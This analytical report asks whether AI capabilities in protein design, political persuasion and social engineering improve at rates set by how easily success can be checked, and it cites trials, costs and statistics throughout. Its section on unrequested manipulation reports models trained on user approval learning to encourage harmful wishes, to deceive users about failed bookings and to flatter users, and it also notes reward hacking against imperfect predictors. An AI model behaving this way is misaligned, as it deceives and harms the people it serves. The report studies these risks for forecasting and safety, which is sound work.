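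Using an imperfect predictor to search through more designs raises both the real quality of the top scorer and the amount by which its score exaggerates that quality. Suppose that real quality and the predictor's error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The top scorer among 100 designs would appear to be 3.5 standard deviations of real quality above average but would really be 1.8 above. Among 10,000 designs, it would appear to be 5.4 above but would really be 2.7 above. The extra search is worthwhile, but anyone who reads only the score will expect twice the improvement they get.

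Anthropic's results suggest that its search was still in this useful range. When Claude Mythos Preview designed for one target at a time, with nearly three times the computing budget per target, its success rate was 35.1%, compared with 26.7% when it worked on 14 targets at once. The two sets of targets weren't identical, though, and working on one target at a time may also have helped.

Training against a predictor is riskier than using it to choose among candidates. The predictor's errors aren't random, so a model that receives thousands of rewards can learn which kinds of design the predictor overrates, much as a model rewarded for crashes can learn to find the same easy software flaw repeatedly. The designs can then get worse while their scores rise. To notice this, a trainer has to send some designs to a laboratory throughout training, which brings back part of the original delay. Claims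 based only on predictions deserve less weight for the same reason. OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computed design test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those designs still await laboratory tests.

Rubrics are the easiest check to extend to new tasks, but they are the furthest from the physical result. Smith and colleagues tried one kind of written judgement in their first three rounds, when a second language model playing a senior scientist critiqued GPT-5's designs and the team used its scores to choose which to run. Some of the best recipes came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs also fell in the two rounds that used no scoring. The team drew no firm conclusion, but there is little sign that the critic could recognise a good recipe.

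A rubric can also penalise a good idea because it is unusual. Scientists generally avoid concentrating the kind of bacteria that OpenAI used because they consider the cells fragile, but concentrating them produced the 36-fold gain. An expert writing criteria in advance might well have marked the idea down, whereas the colony count measured only how well it worked.

### What would change the forecast

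Automation already speeds up small, standard reactions that produce a numerical result, and prediction speeds up the choice of what to test. Much of biology is still slow, because cells need time to grow and a project with many dependent steps has to wait for each one. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* quotes Anthropic as calling binding just the first step towards a drug-like molecule. Effects on a whole organism take longer to measure than binding between two proteins, and they matter more for judging biological danger. The evidence so far supports forecasting the fast and slow parts of biology separately, and expecting rapid progress mainly in the fast ones.

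The number of completed rounds, and how much people have to do between them, are more informative than the number of experiments. More experiments alone would not be a reason to revise the forecast for the slow parts. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a suitable scale, which grades an agent by the outermost feedback loop it can reliably complete without a required human decision. A laboratory that ran 15 rounds a month on an unfamiliar problem, with nobody repairing the procedure between rounds or during them, would be well beyond anything Smith and colleagues showed.

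Variety matters as much as speed, because training needs many tasks. If one robotic laboratory could switch among hundreds of tasks without staff writing a new procedure for each, developers could start to train on biology as they now train on code. The most persuasive sign of this change would be a model that practised on physical results from some of those tasks and then did better on laboratory tasks it had not trained on. Computer predictions could have a similar effect if they became accurate enough to replace most assays. They would have to be right about what a molecule does as well as whether it binds, including for targets unlike those in the training data.

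Robots could also make biology more dangerous before they make models learn faster. Novices in the laboratory trials were held back in large part by bench work, and a robot that could follow plain-English instructions and match a skilled person's results would remove much of that obstacle. The user would still need a sound plan and materials, and would have to get past checks such as DNA order screening.

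## Training chatbots to change political opinions

Testing persuasion requires only people who will talk to a chatbot and then answer a survey. Their answers arrive within minutes but vary a lot from person to person, so the first prediction is that persuasive skill will grow more slowly than hacking skill. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The survey answers, though noisy, were good enough to train some chatbots to be considerably more persuasive.

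### Measuring a change of opinion

British adults recruited online rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then talked for an average of seven turns and nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the policy again. A control group talked to a model about something unrelated, such as pets or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in points on the scale.

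In the first experiment, conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted participants' ratings by 8.8 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of the immediate shift after a conversation may be politeness towards a chatbot that has just spent nine minutes making a case. A system trained on these ratings would learn to produce polite agreement as well as real changes of mind.

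### Choosing replies with a reward model

A reward model predicts how well another model's answer would score if somebody checked it. Hackenburg and colleagues made one by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. They used versions of each conversation cut off at each turn, so it learned to predict the final change from an unfinished conversation. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next message, which made it less likely to memorise the examples.

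In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This is run-time search guided by a prediction, much like ordering only the protein designs that software expects to bind. These scores were not used to train the persuading model. The team did retrain two of Meta's open-weight Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.3 points, within the margin of error.

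The study's best-known figures, gains of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting, are relative. The table gives the absolute effects.

| Change | Effect without it, in points | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, both Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, companies' finished models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
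| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the training computation (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

With the reward model, the smaller Llama had an effect of 9.0 points, slightly more than the 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without it. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the reward model that chose the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, a large model. An outsider would have to obtain that reward model or train a similar one. At the $10 a conversation assumed earlier, 56,283 training conversations would cost about $560,000.

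The companies' finished models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write replies that resemble one another, so the reward model has less to choose between. Similarly, in OpenAI's hacking experiment, gpt-oss already had a lot of general training and gained little from more specialised practice.

### Information and accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the study's conditions. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

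The extra claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about two percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

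Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so its persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from false claims. AISI, which took part in the research, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and then turn to weaker material. The reward depended only on changes of opinion, so it did not penalize false claims.

Factual argument may not keep its advantage in newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the same instruction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but it nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. A reward model trained on older models' conversations could therefore favour a style that makes a newer model less persuasive.

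### How many conversations a comparison takes

The study's comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, with about 10,600 people, had a standard error of 0.30 points. This implies that opinion scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points (0.30 × √10,600 / 2) after adjusting for people's initial opinions, somewhat less than the 20 points assumed earlier.

Suppose one strategy moves people by 10 points on average and another by 11, with a standard deviation of 15 points for each. If each strategy is tried in a single conversation, the better one produces the larger shift only about 52% of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/1)², or about 3,500 conversations for each strategy. At $10 a conversation, the comparison would cost about $70,000.

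By contrast, one run is usually enough to show whether an exploit works. Comparing two strategies for writing exploits still takes many attempts, because luck affects the results. If one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 55%, which is also a 10% improvement, telling them apart takes about 1,560 attempts with each. Persuasion needs a little over twice as many, so its disadvantage is much smaller than the single-run comparison suggests. The larger difference is that an attacker can reuse a working exploit on the same software, while a conversation that changed one person's mind may not persuade the next person.

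Training doesn't have to settle each comparison separately, because the same conversations can test many features at once. If half of the 56,283 conversations share a feature, such as citing a statistic early on, the full set is large enough to detect an effect of about 0.35 points.

### Whether newer models persuade better

Chatbots' persuasiveness has grown unevenly. In the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect was 8.4 points for GPT-3.5, 8.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.4 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released more than two years after GPT-3.5. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 in the third experiment, although the model was probably no larger than the August version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the increase between the two GPT-4o versions to changes in OpenAI's later-stage training, but the company hasn't described that training in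 enough detail to identify the cause.

Chen and colleagues tested more recent models on 19,145 Americans in two rounds, in August and November 2025. They measured how much a conversation raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side. On immigration, the August models raised it by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. They conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

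Their two rounds can't be compared directly, because in the second the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. But Grok 4 was tested in both, so it can serve as a rough reference point. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was 1.0 percentage point behind Grok 4 in August, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead of it in November. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9. Each of these changes has a margin of error of up to about five points, and all three depend on the same Grok 4 results, so they are only weak evidence of growth in persuasiveness within a few months.

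The attitude scale has a ceiling, so a rise from 8.4 to 11.4 points over two years can't fairly be called slow just because hacking horizons multiply several times a year. People who initially disagreed had more room to move, and the most persuasive combinations in the study shifted them by 26 points. The better evidence for slow growth in persuasion is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had nearly the same effect, even though GPT-4o was more capable in most other respects.

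### Simulated listeners

Using language models as listeners could make it much easier to check whether persuasion has worked. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that was trained by reinforcement learning against a somewhat larger listener model. It became more persuasive to that listener and to others not used in training, but remained less persuasive than the leading models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that rewards the persuading model after every turn, based on how far the listener model's internal belief has moved. Measuring this takes a single pass through the listener model, and the gains again carried over to listeners not used in training.

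But the unfamiliar listeners were also language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that in earlier comparisons with real survey answers, simulated participants gave less varied answers than people and distorted the links between people's characteristics and their opinions.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how opinions change during a conversation. They had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for each person's belief after every message. About half the people barely moved, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back. Ordinary simulated listeners didn't reproduce this pattern, and they responded too readily to a naive persuader. The choice of simulator also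 changed which of the leading models appeared most persuasive.

Moore and colleagues built a better simulated listener by giving it an explicit network of related beliefs. It splits each message into separate claims, raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs each claim concerns, and writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. On a 100-point scale of how human the listener seemed, this version scored 81, real people scored 80 and an ordinary simulated listener scored 65. However, a language model gave those scores, so they depend on another imperfect check.

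More simulated conversations can remove noise but not bias. If one strategy is really one point worse than another but the simulator scores it two points too high, it will still come out ahead after a million conversations. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, from January 2026, reports gains from training with simulated users but leaves tests with real users to future work. Persuasion would support the fourth prediction only if models that practise on simulated listeners also became more persuasive to people.

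### One conversation and a campaign

Strategic persuasion involves much more than one conversation. A political campaign has to get people's attention, decide whom to approach and when, respond to events, and keep opinions changed until election day while its opponents argue the other side. The participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had already agreed to take part for a fee. They usually kept talking well beyond the two turns needed to earn it, which suggests real interest. But the researchers doubt that people would talk to a chatbot for that long outside a survey.

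Much of the effect also fades. One month after the first experiment, GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size. In a second set of conversations, 42% remained. The effect of the 200-word written message fell from 6.1 points to 3.0, so by then the conversation had almost no advantage over it. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which neither conversations nor tailored messages seemed to work better than a single basic argument.

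In a separate study of voters, the effect faded at a similar rate, with about a third of the initial shift remaining weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the initial shift in voters' ratings of candidates was about ten points in Canada and Poland, but only a little over two in the American presidential race. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard a lot about both candidates, though the countries differ in other ways too.

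The reward model's success is good evidence against a strong version of the first prediction, in which noisy checks prevent fast improvement. Enough conversations averaged out the noise, and choosing among a dozen replies raised a small model's effect by half. The result is much weaker evidence about strategic persuasion, because the researchers trained the reward model on the same short-term survey answers they used to measure its success. A system learning to run a campaign would need feedback on choices whose results appear months later, when rival messages and news events have also affected them.

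Even for a single conversation, comparing strategies takes far more people if the aim is a lasting change. Suppose the better strategy's one-point lead fades at the same rate as GPT-4o's effect, leaving 0.36 points after a month. If answers vary as much as before, detecting that lead takes about 27,000 people for each strategy, nearly eight times as many as on the first day.

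## Clicks, replies and payments as training signals for social engineering

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving away access, information or money. The deceiver wants an action, and an action is easier to check than a belief. A web server logs a click as it happens, a reply arrives in an inbox and a payment appears in an account, so checking success doesn't require a survey that people might answer dishonestly.

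The records can still mislead, because a payment may come only after weeks of conversation and people sometimes click out of curiosity. Most messages get no response, so even a clear signal is noisy. If one email gets clicks from 5% of recipients and another from 5.5%, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards takes about 31,000 recipients for each. Detecting a similar 10% improvement in political persuasion took about 3,500 conversations for each strategy. But a message costs almost nothing to send, while each of those conversations cost an estimated $10.

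### An advertising model trained on clicks

The best-documented case of training on such signals is lawful. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta, Facebook's owner, built to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta took old ads for which advertisers had written several versions of the text, and compared pairs of versions with the same picture, title and target audience. Every version had at least 2,000 views, and the one with the higher click rate in each pair counted as better. This produced about 7 million pairs. If no ad had more than five versions, which make ten pairs, the data represent at least 7 billion views.

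The team used the pairs to train a reward model, then used its scores to train a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. These scores were predictions based on clicks on human writers' work, and the language model never received clicks on its own work.

The reward model predicted poorly, picking the better text in about 57% of the pairs it hadn't seen, when guessing would give 50%. Noise in the click data probably caused some of the errors. With 2,000 views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.3% gets more clicks than one with a true rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often appear wrong.

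The model still improved. For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either the click-trained model or one that had only learned to imitate selected ads. Click rates were about 3.3% with the click-trained model and 3.1% with the other, a relative gain of 6.7%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for that gain of about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that do best, so some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from.

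The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show whether either wrote better ads than people do. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a harder standard, counting a generated ad as a success only if it gets a higher click rate in live testing than the human-written ad for the same item.

Advertisers ultimately want sales, but purchases were too rare and noisy for Meta to use as the reward. Meta used clicks instead, and still had to stop training early because the predicted scores kept rising after the text began to turn irrelevant or repetitive. Protein designers risk the same problem when they train against an imperfect predictor.

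### Acting without agreeing

Someone who wants a model to get people to act can't simply train it on opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

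The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type. How much a combination changed opinions was almost uncorrelated with how many signatures it gained. The 8,000 responses were spread over so many groups that chance could hide a modest link. But the second experiment gave a similar result. Arguing with facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, yet it gained the fewest signatures of eight strategies.

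Google DeepMind researchers also found that a model can change people's beliefs without significantly changing what they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of conversations with Gemini 3 Pro and one-sided information cards on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In a financial task, the model changed both people's beliefs and their willingness to stake bonus money. In a health task, it changed beliefs about food supplements but had no significant effect on whether people sought advice or gave up money for a trial.

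Payments are the most direct evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. People may give away a pound they have just received more readily than their savings, so the result is weak evidence about large frauds.

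About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A lasting effect matters less to a fraudster than to a political campaigner, because the fraudster has the money as soon as the victim pays. A system learning from payments therefore doesn't need to wait months to see whether the effect lasted.

### Trials of phishing and scam conversations

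Phishing messages pose as legitimate ones to get a click, a password or a payment. By 2024, AI-written versions seemed about as effective as those written by experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested 101 participants and reports click rates of 54% for AI-written emails, 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for a control group. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% figures is nearly 20 points. The AI emails clearly beat the control emails, but they could have been much better or worse than the experts'.

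A later trial found a much lower click rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked. That is 11% of the people and 4.5% of the emails. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them careful, and the trial included no human-written emails for comparison. The people and messages also differed from those in the earlier trial, so the drop from 54% doesn't show that AI got worse.

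Two studies surveyed people about AI-written phishing but recorded no clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed simulated emails to 180 American workers, who knew the emails weren't real. The odds of a worker saying they would open the link rose by 28% with each added level of workplace detail, though wrong details made people suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as high in quality and not very suspicious. The petition experiments give reason to doubt that survey answers like these predict actions.

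Long conversations are harder to test. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied the trust-building stage of romance scams, in which criminals befriend victims for weeks before steering them into fake investments. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with an AI system and a person, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to comply, and the human got 18%.

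That gap amounts to about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, and the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not practised criminals. The trial is good evidence that an AI can keep up such a relationship for a week, but it can't establish how much better the AI would be than a real scammer.

It also shows how slow this kind of feedback can be. Each conversation took seven days, about as long as some laboratory experiments, and produced a single yes or no.

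### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A model rewarded for how people respond to it may learn to manipulate them, even if its developer only wants satisfied users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open-weight models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In therapy-style conversations, the models learned to encourage harmful wishes when that earned a thumbs-up. This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies. The models learned to recognise those users from the information they had about them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

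Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and mixing safety examples into the training didn't help much. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked in some settings. But in a task where a travel-booking tool kept failing, filtering only changed how the model deceived users. It learned to talk them out of booking instead of telling them that their booking had gone through.

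The users were simulated, and the researchers picked situations in which they expected trouble, so the experiments show that this can happen but not how often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case with real users, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. People in a small trial had liked it, and OpenAI released it despite some expert testers' doubts, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, but it had changed several other things at the same time.

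Training a model on audience responses doesn't always make it more dishonest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. With one training method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Both models made misleading sales claims more often after training, but still in fewer than 3% of pitches. Manipulative tactics may not work reliably enough for a model to learn them in every setting. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use such tactics in conversations about public policy, it used them in 30% of its replies instead of 9%, but it didn't change more people's minds.

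El and Zou also tested whether practice on simulated people carries over to real ones, which matters for the fourth prediction. Simulated customers preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the untrained model's 55.9% of the time, and real people did in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the practice does carry over, but the test covered only one model and one task, and people only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

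### Who gets to see the outcomes

Meta can learn from billions of ad views because it loses very little when an ad fails. A criminal group has fewer outcomes to learn from, and any recipient of its messages might report them. A report can lead to a blocked account or a police investigation, much as an alarm can end a network intrusion.

Some criminal groups are nevertheless large. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-scam operations, and mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 87% of them handled first contact and trust-building, and scam workers typically manage dozens of conversations at once. If each of these workers managed two dozen, the division would have about 6,300 conversations under way. If each conversation lasted two months, the division would complete about 38,000 a year, two-thirds of the number that trained the political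 reward model.

Payments would be much rarer. If one conversation in a hundred led to a payment, the division would receive about 380 a year, spread over many scripts and invented identities. That is too few to learn much about which choices worked. Replies are more common, but a model rewarded for replies might learn to have pleasant conversations with people who never pay.

The groups already learn from results, though more slowly, as managers refine scripts and share chatbot prompts that have worked well. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That could change as model prices fall, and a group without a compound would also be harder to raid.

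A group may not need its own training data. The AI partner in the week-long trial ran on ordinary commercial models, and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed the canvassers when given only written instructions. Developers train such models to be attentive and helpful in conversation, and those skills evidently also help them win trust.

### Hacking or persuasion

The answer depends partly on who is doing the learning, as a comparison on Wei's five properties shows. The entries are again judgements.

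| | Advertising platform | Criminal group | Closest activity for the criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High: a click or purchase happened or did not | High: the group gets the password or money or does not | Writing an exploit |
| Speed | Seconds for a click, longer for a purchase | Seconds for a click, weeks or months for a large payment | Intruding into a live network |
| Scalability | Billions of views | Thousands of conversations, with some risk of exposure | Intruding into a live network |
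| Low noise | Poor for one person, good for large averages | Poor, with few payments to average | Changing beliefs |
| Continuous reward | Good: click rates and sales come in degrees | Partial: replies, clicks and sums paid | Intruding into a live network |

For criminals, social engineering is more like hacking than political persuasion, because success is unambiguous and doesn't have to last. Within hacking, it is closer to live intrusion than to exploit writing, because a group can't practise on a private copy of its victim, and a person who has seen through one attempt will be harder to fool with the next. The verifier's law would therefore predict slower improvement than in exploit writing, unless skill from lawful training keeps transferring to social engineering. The law predicts much faster progress for a platform that can average over millions of people.

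Phishing would still be dangerous if AI improved at it slowly because, as with live intrusion, a low success rate is enough for an attacker with many targets, such as an organisation's staff. At the 4.5% click rate in the trial with older volunteers, 50 emails would produce at least one click about 90% of the time, if each recipient decided independently. The defender's best chance is that another recipient reports the message in time.

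## How well ease of checking predicted the trends

The central claim of the verifier's law has been fairly accurate, since hacking skill has grown very fast and nothing measured in laboratory biology or persuasion clearly matches that growth. The law's more detailed predictions have been less accurate.

| Prediction | Verdict | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill grows faster than wet-lab and persuasive skill | Probably true | Moderate | Nobody has measured all three in the same unit |
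| Within hacking, the most checkable parts grow fastest | Mixed: slightly favoured for exploit writing over finding flaws, but not for exploit writing over attacking undefended networks | Weak | Few tests follow successive models on both skills |
| Targeted training pays off most where checking is cheap | Open: large gains on some hacking tasks, but OpenAI's one comparison favoured biology | Weak | No experiment has trained a model on slow feedback |
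| Making checks cheaper speeds up a domain | Plausible: better design software made each protein test more informative | Weak | No experiment has changed only the check |

The mixed result within hacking shows a weakness in the law itself. Models came to solve a hardened simulated network reliably, and they improved at other multi-step attacks. For CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Under the law, models should have improved more slowly at network intrusion than at exploit writing, because nobody can reset a live network.

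The speed of progress in intrusion is a weak test of the law, because a defender could explain either outcome. Fast progress fits because success is easy to check on simulated networks, and slow progress would have fit because success is hard to check on live ones. For a stronger test, somebody would have to rate how checkable each activity is, and say whether simulations count, before seeing the progress.

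### Where growth rates share a unit

Hacking and software engineering ability can both be measured by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can finish, and time horizons in the two fields grew at nearly the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure to other fields using public scores on nine benchmarks. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and worked out which horizon would produce that score. Any single result is therefore noisy.

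Horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions were similar, at roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. This fits the idea that ease of checking affects how fast horizons grow more than how long they are. A program can usually check whether a computer task ended in the right state, so models can practise these tasks, but their horizons started out short for other reasons. On one benchmark, the designers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

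Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate it grows about 1.5 times a year, compared with eight times a year for a skill that doubles every 4 months. The law would predict this, because learning from mistakes on real roads is slow and expensive. But the slow growth could also come from having to run the model on a car's small onboard computer, or from more realistic measurement, since self-driving was the only field that METR measured outside benchmarks.

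METR had no data on laboratory work or persuasion, and a time horizon might not suit either. It makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which wasn't the case for questions about videos, where scores were barely lower for longer videos. Growing cells takes weeks mainly because cells grow slowly, so total time would be a poor guide to difficulty, and hands-on time would probably be better. In persuasion, a 20-minute conversation isn't obviously harder than a ten-minute one, and there is no agreed point at which it succeeds. Time horizons are more promising for written biology. METR's list of possible future experiments includes ProtocolQA, a test of fixing laboratory protocols, and CVE-Bench, a test of attacking web applications. Timing people on both would put written biology and hacking on one scale.

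UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report measures hacking, biology and persuasion in different units: hours of expert time for hacking, percentage above or below PhD-level experts for biology, and percentage points of opinion change for persuasion. It plots persuasion against the computing power used in training, without dates, so the chart doesn't show growth per year. The report came out in December 2025, and AISI's website still featured that first edition in October 2026.

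The odds of success (successes divided by failures) allow a rough comparison of progress in hacking and biology. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, the best models went from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% about two years later, so their odds rose at least tenfold, or a little over threefold a year. On open-ended biology questions, where experts scored 38%, models rose from about 23% in 2022 (40% below the experts) to about 61% in 2025 (60% above them). Their odds rose about fivefold in three years, or 1.7-fold a year.

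Hacking improved faster than biology by this calculation, but the result is uncertain because nobody has matched the two tests for how widely their questions vary in difficulty. The same improvement in a model raises the odds of success less when difficulty varies more. The biology test also used written questions that a computer could grade, so the results are weak evidence about laboratory skill, which should improve even more slowly if the law holds.

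Within biology, AI seems to help less when success is checked in the laboratory than when it is checked on paper. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Active Site's laboratory trial estimated a benefit of a factor of 1.4, but its result was also consistent with no benefit. UK AISI also reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rate for people without AI, and keener participants may have both asked more questions and succeeded more often.

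GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network much faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra had. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. Both results concern the same newer model, so general improvements can't easily explain the difference between hacking and biology. But this is only one release, and biology tests that models already do well on can't show much further gain.

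Broader surveys are consistent with this pattern but add little evidence for it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an assessment backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports especially rapid progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. Mathematics and coding are among the easiest skills to check, but they are also among the easiest to measure, so they would be prominent in any such survey.

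### Why biology reached a danger threshold first

The most obvious problem for the law is the order in which OpenAI's models reached the company's capability thresholds. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which stronger safeguards apply, but judged its hacking skill to be below High and about the same as that of an earlier model, o3.

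OpenAI defines its High threshold differently in the two fields. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model in hacking as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target. A model could therefore reach the biology threshold by giving good advice, but to reach the hacking threshold it would have to come closer to doing the work competently itself. If the hacking threshold had required only meaningful help to a novice, OpenAI's models might well have reached High in hacking before biology.

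A model can also learn to give advice from text. On OpenAI's test of obscure practical knowledge about making biological weapons, every model tested scored above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts. Seven outside specialists who tried ChatGPT agent without its refusals rated its answers to non-agentic questions about as good as an expert's, but found it weaker at carrying out tasks. They also warned that an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skill, and that errors in the model's details could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

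Not all the written tests favoured the models. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42%, including those OpenAI compared in February 2026. UK AISI, however, had used its own questions and found leading models almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting. The result evidently depends heavily on which experts and questions the testers choose.

The biology threshold also comes sooner because a biological attack could do more harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will tolerate an expected loss of one life a year from each kind of misuse. If a biological attack would kill 100,000 people and a cyberattack 100, the developer has to act once the yearly chance of a biological attack reaches one in 100,000, but can wait until the chance of a cyberattack reaches one in 100. OpenAI doesn't publish such a calculation, but it says it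 gives biology priority over chemistry because the potential harm is more severe.

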